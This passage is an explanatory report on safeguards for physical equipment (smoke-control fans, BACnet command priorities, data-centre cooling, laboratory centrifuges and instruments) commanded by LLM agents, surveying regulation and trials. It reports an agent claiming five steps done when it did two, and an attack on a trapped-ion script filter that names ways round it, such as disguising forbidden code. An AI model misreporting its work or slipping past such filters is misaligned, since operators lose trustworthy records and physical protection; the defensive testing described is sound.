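A smoke-control system uses fans and dampers to keep smoke out of escape routes. NFPA 92, the US standard for these systems, requires control equipment to be listed under UL 864, which means a test laboratory has confirmed that the equipment meets that standard. The evaluation includes the power supply, the firefighters' display, the software and the priority of different signals (NFPA, 2023).

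The listing applies to particular products and versions. Johnson Controls' *UL 864 10th Edition UUKL and ORD C100 13UUKLC Smoke Control Listing* describes its system as a set of specifically listed hardware and software components. If equipment listed under different editions of UL 864 shares a building, an Ethernet switch must isolate each edition. An owner cannot assume a listed system remains listed after someone adds an agent.

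Many buildings use the same fans for smoke control and everyday ventilation. KMC Controls' *Smoke Control Manual for KMC Conquest Systems* argues that this makes them more reliable, because occupants soon complain when a fan fails. Fans used only in a fire can fail unnoticed, so they need a weekly self-test. An agent that adjusts the ventilation in a building with shared fans is also controlling equipment that people may need to survive a fire.

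KMC Controls tells installers to isolate any component without a UL 864 listing from the smoke-control network. The system must check whether smoke commands can get through, detect a failure within 75 seconds and sound an alarm at the firefighters' panel, even when there is no fire.

A fire also changes which protections apply. Normally, a thermostat stops the fan if the heating coil might freeze. In smoke-control mode, the system bypasses this thermostat and lets the fan run until it fails, because protecting an escape route matters more than protecting the coil. An agent should therefore not stop the fan to save the coil in this mode. The limits on duct pressure and motor overload still apply, since a burst duct or a burning motor would create a new hazard.

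### How BACnet chooses between commands

BACnet is a common language for building equipment, maintained by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. A schedule, an operator and a fire system may all want to control the same fan, so BACnet gives the fan a list of 16 slots called a priority array. Slot 1 has the highest priority. Chipkin's *What is a BACnet priority array?* lists the slots with a standard purpose:

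| Slot | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety |
| 2 | Automatic life safety |
| 5 | Critical equipment control |
| 6 | Minimum on and off times |
| 8 | Manual operator |
| Others | Available for the designer to assign |

Each command goes into the slot for its priority, and the fan follows the highest-priority slot that contains a value. A sender withdraws its command by writing "NULL", which empties the slot. If every slot is empty, the fan uses a default value, as the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains.

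Suppose a supply fan runs by default, an operator uses slot 8, and an agent uses slot 16. During a fire, the smoke-control system first stops the fan to keep it from spreading smoke. A firefighter then decides to run it to push clean air into a corridor.

| Event | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 8 | Slot 16 | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator sets the fan to run | – | – | Run | – | Runs |
| Agent asks it to stop | – | – | Run | Stop | Runs |
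| Smoke control orders a stop | – | Stop | Run | Stop | Stops |
| Firefighter switches it to run | Run | Stop | Run | Stop | Runs |
| Firefighter returns the switch to automatic | – | Stop | Run | Stop | Stops |
| Smoke control releases its command | – | – | Run | Stop | Runs |
| Operator releases the fan | – | – | – | Stop | Stops |
| Agent releases the fan | – | – | – | – | Runs by default |

The operator's release is the risky step for an agent, because the fan then stops in response to a request the agent made before the fire, perhaps when the room was empty. The agent's command stays in the slot until something overwrites or releases it, so the gateway should release the slot automatically after a set time.

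If the fan has a minimum off time of five minutes, the device keeps "stop" in slot 6 for that period, which delays the operator's "run" in slot 8. Smoke control can still start the fan at once because slots 1 and 2 rank above slot 6. A manual from the controller maker WAGO gives a similar example with motorised blinds.

Chipkin's *Why doesn't the present value change?* explains that when two senders share a priority slot, a later command replaces an earlier one, and either sender can release the slot for both. Senders can end up sharing a slot by accident when one omits the priority. According to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, BACnet then uses slot 16, while KMC Controls' own programming language uses slot 9. An agent should have its own slot and specify it in every command.

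An agent also cannot treat a successful reply as proof that anything changed. Under an addendum ASHRAE (2024) approved in September 2024, a command to toggle a light counts as successful even if the command's priority is too low to have any effect. The agent should read back the device's actual value and the priority slot that supplied it.

### What the priority number does not provide

The sender of a BACnet command chooses its priority number. In an ordinary BACnet system, an agent that writes "stop" at priority 1 will override automatic smoke control at priority 2, unless something else blocks the command. KMC Controls' software lets an administrator cap the priority each operator may use, but the cap applies only to commands that pass through that software.

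A command's priority also does not prove who sent it. BACnet Secure Connect, a newer version of the protocol, admits only devices with a trusted certificate, but it originally gave all of them equal authority. A second addendum, which ASHRAE (2024) approved in November 2024, lets a device check the sender's identity and permissions. Chipkin's *BACnet AuthRequest Service* places the new AuthRequest service in the 2024 edition of the standard.

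The permissions, called scopes, suit an agent well. With "adjust", a sender can change setpoints, but it needs "control" to write values that control equipment and "override" to use priorities that would limit normal control. An authorisation can also expire, which would suit an agent that needs access for only one job. ASHRAE gives the example of a hijacked airflow controller that could send false readings to its air handler but could not issue commands as if it were the operator's workstation.

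The identity belongs to a device, so an agent running on the operator's workstation under the same device number would have the operator's permissions. To avoid this, the agent needs its own device number. An older router may also pass on a message without the sender's verified identity, in which case the owner has to reject the command or accept weaker proof.

Finally, the ranking covers only what the designer puts into it. When Honeywell's 301C gas-detection controller sets its relays, it ranks BACnet commands of every priority, 1 to 16, above its own gas events, and its manual includes a warning about this. If one of those relays runs an exhaust fan, an agent's "stop" command at priority 16 could keep the fan off during a gas leak. An installer should check for such exceptions before connecting an agent and, if possible, wire the gas alarm so that no network command can override it.

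Manual and automatic smoke-control commands can also conflict. A Trane manual reproduced on ManualsOnline ranks manual commands issued from anywhere other than the firefighters' panel above the first automatic response. That first response need not override manual settings already in place. If the system treats an agent's command as manual, that command could block the automatic response. The system therefore has to treat the agent's commands as normal building operation, the lowest rank on Trane's list.

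### Google's data-centre cooling

AI was already controlling large cooling systems before LLM agents existed. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the companies let the next version act directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described how it worked:

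1. Every five minutes, the AI in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits set by the operators.
4. It sent the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own limits before carrying it out.

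Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the plant would move smoothly to conventional rules. If the AI violated a safety constraint, the system would switch automatically to a neutral state. The designers also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, giving up some energy savings for safety.

The power needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to more training data. But a comparison with past performance cannot fully separate the AI's effect from that of other changes at the sites, and the figures cover cooling rather than a data centre's total electricity use. Gamble and Gao report that the system ran safely but do not say how often the local checks blocked an action.

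Later published results are more modest. In 2022, DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9% and 13% from live experiments at two commercial sites with Trane, a cooling equipment manufacturer. In 2024, Meta reported that a pilot of a similar learning system at its data centres had cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

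All three systems chose from a defined set of adjustments in well-instrumented plants. An ordinary office has fewer sensors and may have nobody on site at night, so its local controller has to catch more mistakes without help.

### Harms that build up slowly

Some conditions in a building can be harmless for an hour but dangerous after a week, and an interlock may not respond to them. The household agent in the first example had to provide hot water at the lowest cost. It might keep the tank at 45°C because that is warm enough for a shower. *Legionella*, bacteria that can cause a severe form of pneumonia, grow at roughly 20 to 45°C. The tank's cut-out would never trip, because it protects only against overheating.

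HSE advises storing hot water at 60°C or above. The tank's own controller should enforce this minimum, and a mixing valve near the tap should prevent scalding. The tank's temperature is only part of the evidence, because water can cool and stagnate in the pipe to an unused bathroom.

Poor ventilation also takes time to show. Suppose ten people sit in a 100 m³ meeting room and each breathes out 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide a second. Once the level settles,

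rise above outdoor level = carbon dioxide produced / fresh air supplied

With 100 litres of fresh air a second, the rise is 0.05 / 100, or 500 parts per million. If an agent cuts the supply to 25 litres a second to save energy, the rise eventually reaches 2,000. Carbon dioxide would take more than an hour to get two-thirds of the way to its new level, so an agent that checked after ten minutes might conclude the change was harmless. Carbon dioxide at this level is mainly a sign of stale air, but the same cut in ventilation also lets airborne pathogens and pollutants build up.

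Overheating depends on the person as well as the room. An office worker may only be uncomfortable at a temperature that endangers a frail resident who cannot open a window. If an agent switches off the cooling on a hot afternoon because electricity is expensive, the equipment is in a safe state, but the resident keeps getting hotter.

Preventing these harms requires limits on how long a condition lasts as well as on the values themselves. A local controller could record how long the tank has been below 60°C, or how long a bedroom has been above a temperature chosen for its occupant, and take over from the agent when the total gets too high. The agent must not be able to reset the record, and restarting the controller must not erase it.

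A person also needs to check for some harms that develop slowly, such as the growth of *Legionella* in a water system. An ordinary building controller cannot detect the bacteria, so it has to rely on water temperature. A faulty sensor would give the agent and the controller the same wrong reading, and the logs would look normal. Someone should measure the temperature at the taps with a separate thermometer and, where the risk justifies it, send water samples to a laboratory.

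## How do the three regimes compare, and who should approve a device?

The table summarises the usual position in each field.

| | Industrial control | Medical devices | Building automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | A component, a machine or one safety function | A whole device or, in the US, a separately authorised sensor, pump or dosing program | One product, such as a boiler control |
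| Who assesses it | The maker for most machines; independent assessors for safety components and process plants | The FDA in the US; a notified body for higher-risk devices in the EU | Test laboratories and inspectors |
| Assumed source of commands | A control system that may fail and, under EU law, a foreseeable attacker | A paired controller with its own authorisation | Often any device on the network, ranked by priority |
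| Evidence | Hazard analysis, failure rates and tests of the installed protection | Bench tests, software records and often data from patients | Product tests, including deliberate faults |
| Learning software | Possible outside the protection; the current IEC 61508 does not permit it in safety functions | Possible if the regulator accepts the evidence | Rarely addressed, because the management system often needs no certificate |
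| Trigger for reassessment | A change to the protection, or a new hazard that needs new safeguards | A significant change outside an authorised plan | A change to a listed product or version |

None of the three gives a buyer a certificate stating that a device is fit to take commands from an agent.

### Why the regimes differ

Stopping a robot arm usually makes it safe, as does cutting off a boiler's fuel. A simple independent mechanism can do either, so an assessor needs to know little about the controller. An insulin pump can't stay off for long without harming the patient, so the FDA also examines the dosing software. Smoke-control fans may also have to keep running, and the rules for them are much stricter than those for ordinary ventilation.

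The regimes also differ in who bears the risk. A chemical company employs engineers who can study a hazard, and it may lose its own plant if they get it wrong. This is one reason to leave many of the decisions to the company, although workers and neighbours share the danger. Patients and lift passengers cannot inspect the equipment they depend on, so someone else must inspect it first.

The regimes also differ in how standardized their installations are. A maker of medical pumps can spread the cost of a clinical trial over thousands of identical pumps. Every chemical plant is different, so assessors examine the parts and the engineering process. Buildings combine standard products in unique ways, so a fan and a boiler that are each certified can still be dangerous together.

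An agent can make standard equipment part of a unique setup. A laboratory centrifuge is mass-produced, but when an agent runs it together with a robot arm, the combination may exist in only one room and change with every task.

### A common test

The guarantees a device needs are similar in all three fields, and they suggest a short test:

1. The device declares its limits and enforces them whatever the agent sends.
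2. Protection against serious harm works independently of the agent and the ordinary controller.
3. Tests show that the device reaches a safe state after each foreseeable failure, including loss of the agent.
4. The protection is reliable enough for the number of demands an agent may make.
5. The device verifies who sent each command and gives each sender only the rights it needs.
6. The device keeps its own record of commands, trips and changes, and the agent cannot alter it.
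7. A change to anything the assessment relied on triggers a review.

A device must pass every item that applies to it, because a complete log does not make up for a lid that opens too early. A microscope that cannot hurt anyone may not need independent protection. Industrial standards have the best methods for independence and reliability, while the US pump rules are clearer about identity, lost connections and records.

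### The test applied to a laboratory centrifuge

A centrifuge separates a sample by spinning it in a rotor. Suppose a benchtop model has a 5 kg rotor with a radius of 10 cm and a top speed of 15,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). If the rotor is roughly a solid disc, it stores about 31 kilojoules at that speed, the same as the kinetic energy of a small car at 28 km/h. A second rotor, for larger tubes, is rated for only 4,000 rpm. Stress rises with the square of the speed, so at 15,000 rpm the second rotor would be under 14 times its rated stress and would probably break apart.

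| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limits | The centrifuge identifies the rotor and refuses any speed above its rating | One range of 0 to 15,000 rpm for every rotor |
| Independent protection | A second speed sensor can cut the motor's power and hold the lid locked | The lid lock and the motor controller share one speed sensor |
| Safe state | A tester cuts the power and the network at full speed; the lid stays locked until the rotor stops, and nothing restarts when they return | A lock that opens when the power fails |
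| Reliability | An hourly failure rate for the lock under frequent demand | A figure that assumes one demand a year |
| Command identity | The centrifuge rejects commands without a valid key and never lets the agent clear a safety trip | Any computer on the laboratory network can start it |
| Records | Its own log shows the sender, rotor, speed, trips and software version | The agent's summary is the only record |
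| Change control | The laboratory repeats the relevant tests after an update and reviews the set-up before changing the model or adding a robot arm | Firmware that updates itself overnight |

The casing is the last layer of protection. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, if a part could still break up despite other precautions, the maker must position or guard it so that the machine contains the fragments. The maker can demonstrate containment by breaking a rotor at full speed inside the casing. The regulation also requires the maker to design the machine so that users can test its safety functions, and to supply any special equipment they need to do so. The laboratory can therefore repeat the power-cut test itself.

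An agent can use a device much more often than a technician would, which changes the reliability calculation. If it does 60 runs a day and tries to open the lid too early each time, the lock must hold 21,900 times a year. If the risk assessment calls for performance level d, the lock must have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years. The rotor also wears out sooner. If the maker rates it for 50,000 runs, a technician who does 10 runs on each of 250 working days a year would take 20 years to reach that limit, but the agent would take a little over two. The centrifuge should count each rotor's runs and prevent further runs once the rotor reaches its limit.

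The centrifuge has to produce the log because an agent's account may be wrong. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that carries out only the first and last of five steps but reports completing all five. Identifying agents is also still an open problem for the newest connections. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* asks how organisations using the Model Hardware Standard will authenticate agents, restrict their permissions and monitor their commands.

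A centrifuge could pass all seven items and still spin a tube of flammable solvent that the agent should never have loaded.

### Should assessors examine the device alone?

In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026), Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, makes a strong case for starting with the physical process. Koelemij argues that risk comes more from an AI's authority to act than from its capability. A runaway reaction can follow the same path whether an operator, a software defect or an AI started it. Assessors should therefore ask whether the process stays safe when the source of commands is untrustworthy, an assessment that also stays valid when the model changes.

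EU law on AI gives makers a further reason to put protection in the device. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) consider an AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Although efficiency is not a safety function, the AI counts as a safety component if, given the appliance's design, its failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. An AI that only schedules the heating does not count if its failure would cause at most discomfort or a higher bill. An independent cut-out that prevents the dangerous outcomes might therefore change the AI's legal classification.

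The May 2026 draft uses an older definition. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, still bases the test on consequences. AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation or automation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Bellay and colleagues argue that the agent and the equipment should be assessed together. They compare agents with human workers, whose mistakes safety engineers manage partly by redesigning the surrounding system. An agent may not recognise when individually harmless steps combine to cause harm. It may also misunderstand what a command does, as in their example of a command labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. During a long task, it can lose track of a safety instruction it received at the start. Testing the centrifuge alone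 would reveal none of these problems.

The Machinery Regulation also points towards joint assessment in some cases, because it treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to function as a whole towards the same end. A laboratory that lets an agent run an arm, a centrifuge and a plate reader as one workflow may have built such a machine, and would then have to assess how the parts interact. The definition does not mention agents, so it is unclear whether a temporary software link is enough.

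The best approach is to assess the device alone for every hazard it can detect and stop, and with the agent for the rest. The centrifuge should be assessed alone for rotor failure and with the agent for hazards from the contents of the tubes. For an insulin pump, the choice of dose has to be assessed with the agent.

### Should an existing certificate be enough?

Existing certificates cover much of what matters, and makers and assessors know how to use them. The EU has taken this route for AI in machinery. The Commission must replace the AI Act obligations that the July amendment removed with equivalent requirements in the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendment, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. The arrangement for medical devices is narrower and, according to Mondaq's account of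 the provisional deal in May, limits AI Act requirements only where medical device law already has similar requirements.

But these additions will apply only to high-risk AI that is a safety component or is itself a regulated product. They may not affect a centrifuge that has conventional protection and merely takes commands from an agent. A buyer still couldn't tell from the CE mark whether the centrifuge can identify an agent or survive 21,900 demands a year.

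A supplement to the existing certificate would be more useful than a completely new one, which would repeat work such as breaking another rotor that would reveal nothing about the agent. The supplement could report the result for each of the seven items, the demand rate the maker assumed and the software version the assessor tested. Similarly, according to the preamble to the adopted Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), someone who substantially modifies one machine in an assembly should not have to repeat tests on the others if the change does not affect them.

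### Should authority grow with evidence?

A yes-or-no approval is easy to check and suits protective functions. A year of good behavior by an agent is no reason to weaken the lid lock. Koelemij warns that a compromised AI can appear normal while making small changes that are each plausible but together use up the safety margin.

The agent's authority, by contrast, can increase in steps. The laboratory could first let the agent run tubes of water at low speed while a technician watches, then allow full speed, and later allow unattended runs at night. By the 3/n rule, if the agent completes 300 independent runs without a dangerous error, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it makes such an error in no more than about 1% of similar runs. At 60 runs a day, that takes five days. The laboratory can infer little from these runs about a different rotor or kind of sample, so each step needs its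 own evidence.

These two approaches are compatible if the protection must pass in full before the agent starts, and only the agent's authority inside the safe envelope grows after that. Authority must also be able to shrink. After a model update, the agent should return to supervised runs until it passes the tests again. Otherwise, the new model would have permissions that were granted based on the old model's test results.

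### Who should give the approval?

The preamble to the Machinery Regulation favours approval by the maker, who knows the design and production process in detail. It also notes that about 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, so compulsory outside assessment could be expensive for them. But a maker may be too confident in its own product, as AECL was when it gave an unjustified failure probability for the Therac-25. A centrifuge maker also cannot know what each laboratory will put in the tubes.

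The site operator does know, and can respond when the agent changes. Koelemij wants companies that use AI in operations to have clear owners for the AI's decisions, a way to escalate problems, and change management for both models and data sources. Someone must also have the authority to settle conflicts between performance and safety. But the operator benefits from keeping the equipment running, and a small laboratory may have no safety engineer.

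An outside body is more independent, but it cannot visit every site whenever a developer updates a model. EU law has a useful rule for deciding when to require one. The Commission requires outside assessment for a category of machinery if it poses a serious potential risk and has at least one further problem, such as missing standards or uncertain methods for assessing a new technology. By that reasoning, a conventional lid lock would not need an outside assessor, but a neural network that watched the rotor through a camera and decided when to unlock the lid would.

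For most equipment, the maker should therefore approve the device's protection, and the site operator should approve the connection to a particular agent and each increase in that agent's authority. An outside body should check the protection when failure could cause serious injury and the methods are unproven. Medicine needs more outside involvement because the choice of treatment can itself harm the patient, and neither a hospital nor a patient can repeat a clinical trial for each new controller.

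### When does a limits file become a safety component?

TNW says that a file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles may be a regulated safety component. Whether that is right depends on what enforces the limits.

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component as a physical or digital component, including software, that is intended to fulfil a safety function, is placed on the market independently, and endangers people if it fails. The machine must also be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. Suppose a typing error in a file changes an arm's maximum speed near people from 250 mm/s to 2,500 mm/s.

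| How the system uses the file | Effect of the error | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| It only informs the agent; the arm's certified safety function enforces the limit | The arm stops at its own limit | Information, not a safety component |
| The driver also rejects commands above the file's limit, with the certified protection behind it | The certified protection has to act more often | Depends on whether the risk assessment relies on the driver |
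| The driver's check is the only speed limit near people | The arm can hit someone at up to ten times the intended speed | Part of a safety function, and probably a safety component if a company supplies it separately |

A file that only informs the agent can still matter legally. If the arm's maker supplies it, it may be part of the instructions for use. If safety depends on the file's data, the regulation requires the maker to identify the data as critical and protect it from accidental or deliberate corruption.

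Users of Anthropic's system can describe a device in their own words or let an agent interview them, and the resulting file lists the safety limits that "will be enforced". A reader of the file therefore has to find out whether the driver, the arm's ordinary controller or its certified safety system enforces them.

TNW also warns that the maker's own declaration will no longer be enough for high-risk categories. This is true of safety components that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, but not of a fixed list of speeds, which does not learn. "Software ensuring safety functions" is on the regulation's indicative list of safety components but not on the list that requires outside assessment, so its maker can normally assess it without a notified body. If the product counts as a "logic unit", a separate category, the maker can do this only if it follows recognised standards that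 cover all the relevant requirements.

However, if an agent keeps revising the limits from experience and people depend on those limits for protection, the system could need assessment by a notified body. It could also break the rule against changing safety settings in ways that might create a hazard.

The regulation covers products that a business supplies for free, so a company that publishes an open-source driver is not exempt just because it charges nothing. A hobbyist who shares a file outside any commercial activity is probably not placing it on the market, and neither is a laboratory that writes a file only for its own arm. The laboratory is still responsible for using the arm safely.

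Official guidance may settle some of these questions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's machinery experts endorsed a chapter on protection against corruption on 5 November 2026. Drafts on AI-supported safety functions still lacked full approval in October, and the finished guide will not be legally binding. Until the guide appears, anyone writing a limits file can remove much of the doubt by naming the mechanism that enforces each limit and never relying on the file as the only protection.

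## What have trials of agents on real equipment shown?

Trials on real equipment provide good evidence that agents can do useful tasks, but much weaker evidence that their safeguards work. Most published trials took place in research laboratories in 2026, and most reports come from people who built the system or were its first users.

### How the Model Hardware Standard describes a device

In Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS), the driver generates the device description from tags, which are notes where the user records facts that an agent could not learn from the code. Anthropic's example is a robot arm's weight, which matters for moving the arm safely. For the storage tank, a tag could record that the valve takes 20 seconds to close.

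An agent could use that tag to plan a slower fill, but the tag protects the tank only if something enforces it as a limit. QuEra, a quantum computer maker that tried the standard, writes in *Holding the Light* (2026) that MHS enforces a device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. How much protection that gives depends on where in the path the check happens.

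Outsiders could not find this out at launch. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the preview by the technology company noze, found no licence, conformance tests, written security model or official public specification on 29 August, two days after the preview opened. Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after the preview and to publish guidance on safe use, but its announcement gave no date. The specification may have been published since, so it is worth checking before choosing equipment.

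### A duty to refuse

In *LAP*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol that puts software in front of each instrument, which must refuse unsafe tasks. The software publishes a signed card that lists each operation with its limits, interlocks and hazard class. The example card for an X-ray instrument allows a scan to start at an angle between 5 and 120 degrees, and lists the shutter and the door as interlocks.

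The software must reject or abort any task that is outside the declared limits or whose interlocks are not satisfied, and must refuse to run a task if the instrument's calibration has expired. When a value is out of range, the refusal includes the limit so the agent can correct its plan. Receiving the limit would have helped the agents in Joo and Kim's air-drying trial, which lacked information about the limits they were breaking.

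LAP requires more human involvement as the hazard increases:

| Class | Type of operation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Emergency stop | None; always available |
| S1 | Routine and reversible | None |
| S2 | Costly, hard to reverse or using up an irreplaceable sample | An operator, or a policy agreed in advance |
| S3 | Hazardous, such as high voltage or a robot near people | A person with authority over safety, plus confirmation that the interlocks are in place |

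An operator's approval is a digital token that works once and only for the exact values the operator saw. Approval to spin a centrifuge at 4,000 rpm would not permit spinning it at 15,000 rpm.

LAP has not been implemented, so no trial shows how well it works. It also leaves instrument makers to decide how to enforce the physical limits. The signature on a card proves who issued it, but the contents can still be wrong. If a laboratory signed a card that gave 15,000 rpm as the limit for every rotor, the software could follow the protocol perfectly and the weaker rotor could still break apart. Zhu and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest a minimum hazard class for each type of instrument, but there is no agreed list of types yet.

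*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system already in use for sample handling, materials synthesis and device measurement. Engineers write and review a driver for each machine, and the agent can call only the commands in that driver. PUDA checks that each command exists and has all its inputs, and that each input has the right type and is in range. The agent cannot rewrite the driver during an experiment.

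These checks would reject a valve opening of 140% on the storage tank but could accept 100% when the tank was nearly full. Ren and colleagues leave the protection of each device to its driver, its interlocks, laboratory procedures and human review, and do not claim that PUDA makes every command safe. They give no figures for refused commands, faults or accidents.

MHS relies on the user who writes the tags to get the limits right, LAP on the laboratory that signs the card, and PUDA on the engineers who review the driver. A mistake any of them makes about the equipment can leave gaps in its protection.

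### What the agents achieved

The results below are hard to compare, partly because the agent was not always running when the researchers measured them.

| Trial | Result | What controlled the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, drug-dose experiments | About three times faster than before | An agent coordinating several instruments |
| QuEra, laser recovery | 695 successes in 700 trials | A fixed program the agent had written |
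| QuEra, laser tuning | Noise cut to a fifth | An agent adjusting settings and measuring the effect |
| Sputtering system, X-ray mirrors | 2 of 4 mirrors met the target | Recipes the agent wrote, with the agent handling pauses |
| Duke University, trapped ions | Five calibration stages completed | Scripts the agent wrote, after automatic checks |
| Advanced Light Source, particle accelerator | One sweep of 30 settings | A script the agent wrote, after human approval |

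QuEra's computers need lasers held at exact frequencies. When a disturbance knocks a laser off its frequency, an expert takes 5 to 10 minutes to restore it. QuEra let Claude experiment on a test laser and write a recovery program. The company then disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each. The program restored the right frequency in 695 of the 700 trials, within about 14 seconds even for the hardest disturbances.

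Claude was not running during those trials, so the 99.3% success rate is evidence about a fixed program that engineers can read and test, and only indirectly about the agent that wrote it. If the trials were independent, the program's true failure rate would probably be below 1.5%. But the same equipment condition caused all five failures, so the rate could be higher on a system where that condition is more common. The program never reported success when the laser was at the wrong frequency. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times without deliberate disturbance, and the system recovered every time.

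The tuning work is more informative about an agent in control. Claude adjusted 12 linked settings, measured the noise after each change, and repeated this about 12,500 times. The laser had been losing its lock 1.6 times an hour. With the new settings, it stayed locked for about 19 hours without supervision. Measurements from an independent instrument showed that Claude matched an experienced specialist across the measured range and removed a source of noise the specialist had missed. Claude still needed supervision during the project. A QuEra laser expert stopped it more than once from pursuing something that looked right but was not.

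At Carnegie Mellon, the agent ran a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robot arm from three computers with incompatible software. noze reports that the agent's first experiment gave a poor result because the highest concentration was too strong for the measurement. The agent discarded the plate, halved that concentration and repeated the experiment without help.

The agent on the sputtering system had a harder test. The researchers decided in advance that each repeating pair of layers had to be within 3% of its target thickness, and they gave the agent no way to alter the measurements. According to *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, the first two mirrors missed the target by about 20%. After receiving the measurements, the agent corrected its recipe and missed by 2.26%, then by 0.79%. This is good evidence that the agent could learn from results, but it comes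 from only four mirrors. The researchers had planned to make a mirror from a human-written recipe for comparison, but never did. The first author owns the company that sells the control software, which the paper discloses.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) worked with trapped ions, which are charged atoms or molecules that electric fields hold in place, in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. Their agent wrote the code for five stages of calibration and needed advice during one of them. It needed much more help to cancel magnetic interference from the power supply. The operators repeatedly had to redirect it when it kept refining an approach that no longer improved the results.

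Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025), in *Osprey*, describe a single request to an agent at the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator that produces X-rays for experiments. The agent found the right controls among more than 10,000 channels and wrote a script that moved magnets through 30 positions and back while measuring the beam. An expert would have needed a couple of hours to prepare this. A person had to approve every step that controlled the machine, so the demonstration shows little about what the agent would do without approval. Hellert and colleagues report no test with a deliberately introduced fault.

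### Tests of the safeguards

A trial that ends without an accident is weak evidence that a safeguard works, because the safeguard may never have had to act. Deliberately creating a dangerous condition provides better evidence.

The Carnegie Mellon team did this six times, each with a different fault: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked all six before any device moved. But six trials are very few. Even if they were independent and equally difficult, a system that failed 39% of the time would still have a 5% chance of blocking all six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Each fault was also tested only once, so there is very little evidence about any one of them.

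All six faults were present before anything moved, so the team tested permissives rather than trips. An emergency stop that is already active when the agent starts is easier to handle than one pressed while the arm is swinging. A plate that slips from the gripper mid-move is harder to detect than one that was never there.

The trapped-ion work includes the most thorough attack on a safeguard, a filter that runs each of the agent's scripts in a simulation, lists every operation the script would perform and compares each one with limits the operators have set for that device. If a script uses a device without limits, the filter blocks it until a person decides whether it may run. The filter rejects outright any script that operates the gas valve of an oxygen supply, and the agent has no connection to the oven that produces the atoms.

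Wang and colleagues attacked a copy of this filter at the University of Maryland with 1,932 scripts and about 250 tests of its internal parts. The filter rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including those in which a loop built up to the limit gradually. Attempts to reuse an approval for a different command all failed. The tests ran on real control hardware, but without any ions in the trap.

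The trapped-ion filter also approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts in a control set. By the 3/n rule, it probably blocks fewer than 0.5% of similar scripts. A filter that approved everything would get the same result, so the evidence for safety has to come from the scripts it rejected. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* also quotes the 631 figure, but it is a result for the trapped-ion filter, not the sputtering system.

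The attack also exposed gaps. The filter searches each script for forbidden code before the simulation, but an attacker can rewrite the code so that the search misses it. Another route let a file the agent had written run before any review. The simulation does not reproduce every feature of the devices. It also assumes that the ion detector never counts any light, so the filter checks only one of the paths that a script reacting to measurements could take. The filter tries to reject such scripts, but a disguised one could pass the simulation and then behave differently on the equipment.

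Wang and colleagues designed the filter for an agent that makes mistakes, not one that tries to get around it. The results support that use, provided the operators list the right limits. If several lasers are safe separately but too powerful together, the filter will detect the danger only if someone has set a limit on their combined power.

The sputtering system has a simpler arrangement, in which the same interlocks apply to commands from the agent and from the operators' panels. Everyday use by people therefore helps reveal faults in the protection the agent depends on. The control software also rechecks the agent's permissions for every command. The researchers describe these mechanisms from the documentation and source code, and nobody has deliberately tried to defeat them.

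Other laboratories restrict agents in similar ways but have not published comparable attacks. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), the agent runs on a separate computer and cannot reach the instrument drivers. A fixed program checks each request against numerical ranges and safety rules before the request becomes a job for the equipment. The agent may read the control code, but a person must approve any change to it.

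Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, advise against relying on the agent to enforce physical limits. Their advice draws on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, another X-ray facility. They also describe a weakness in one of their own tools, a server that passes an agent's commands to an instrument. The server can refuse only the commands that pass through it, so it cannot detect another program, or a person, moving the same motor. Limits enforced above the device usually have this weakness. The server also has no approval step, so commands reach the instrument without human review unless the agent's software requires it.

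### Mistakes within the limits

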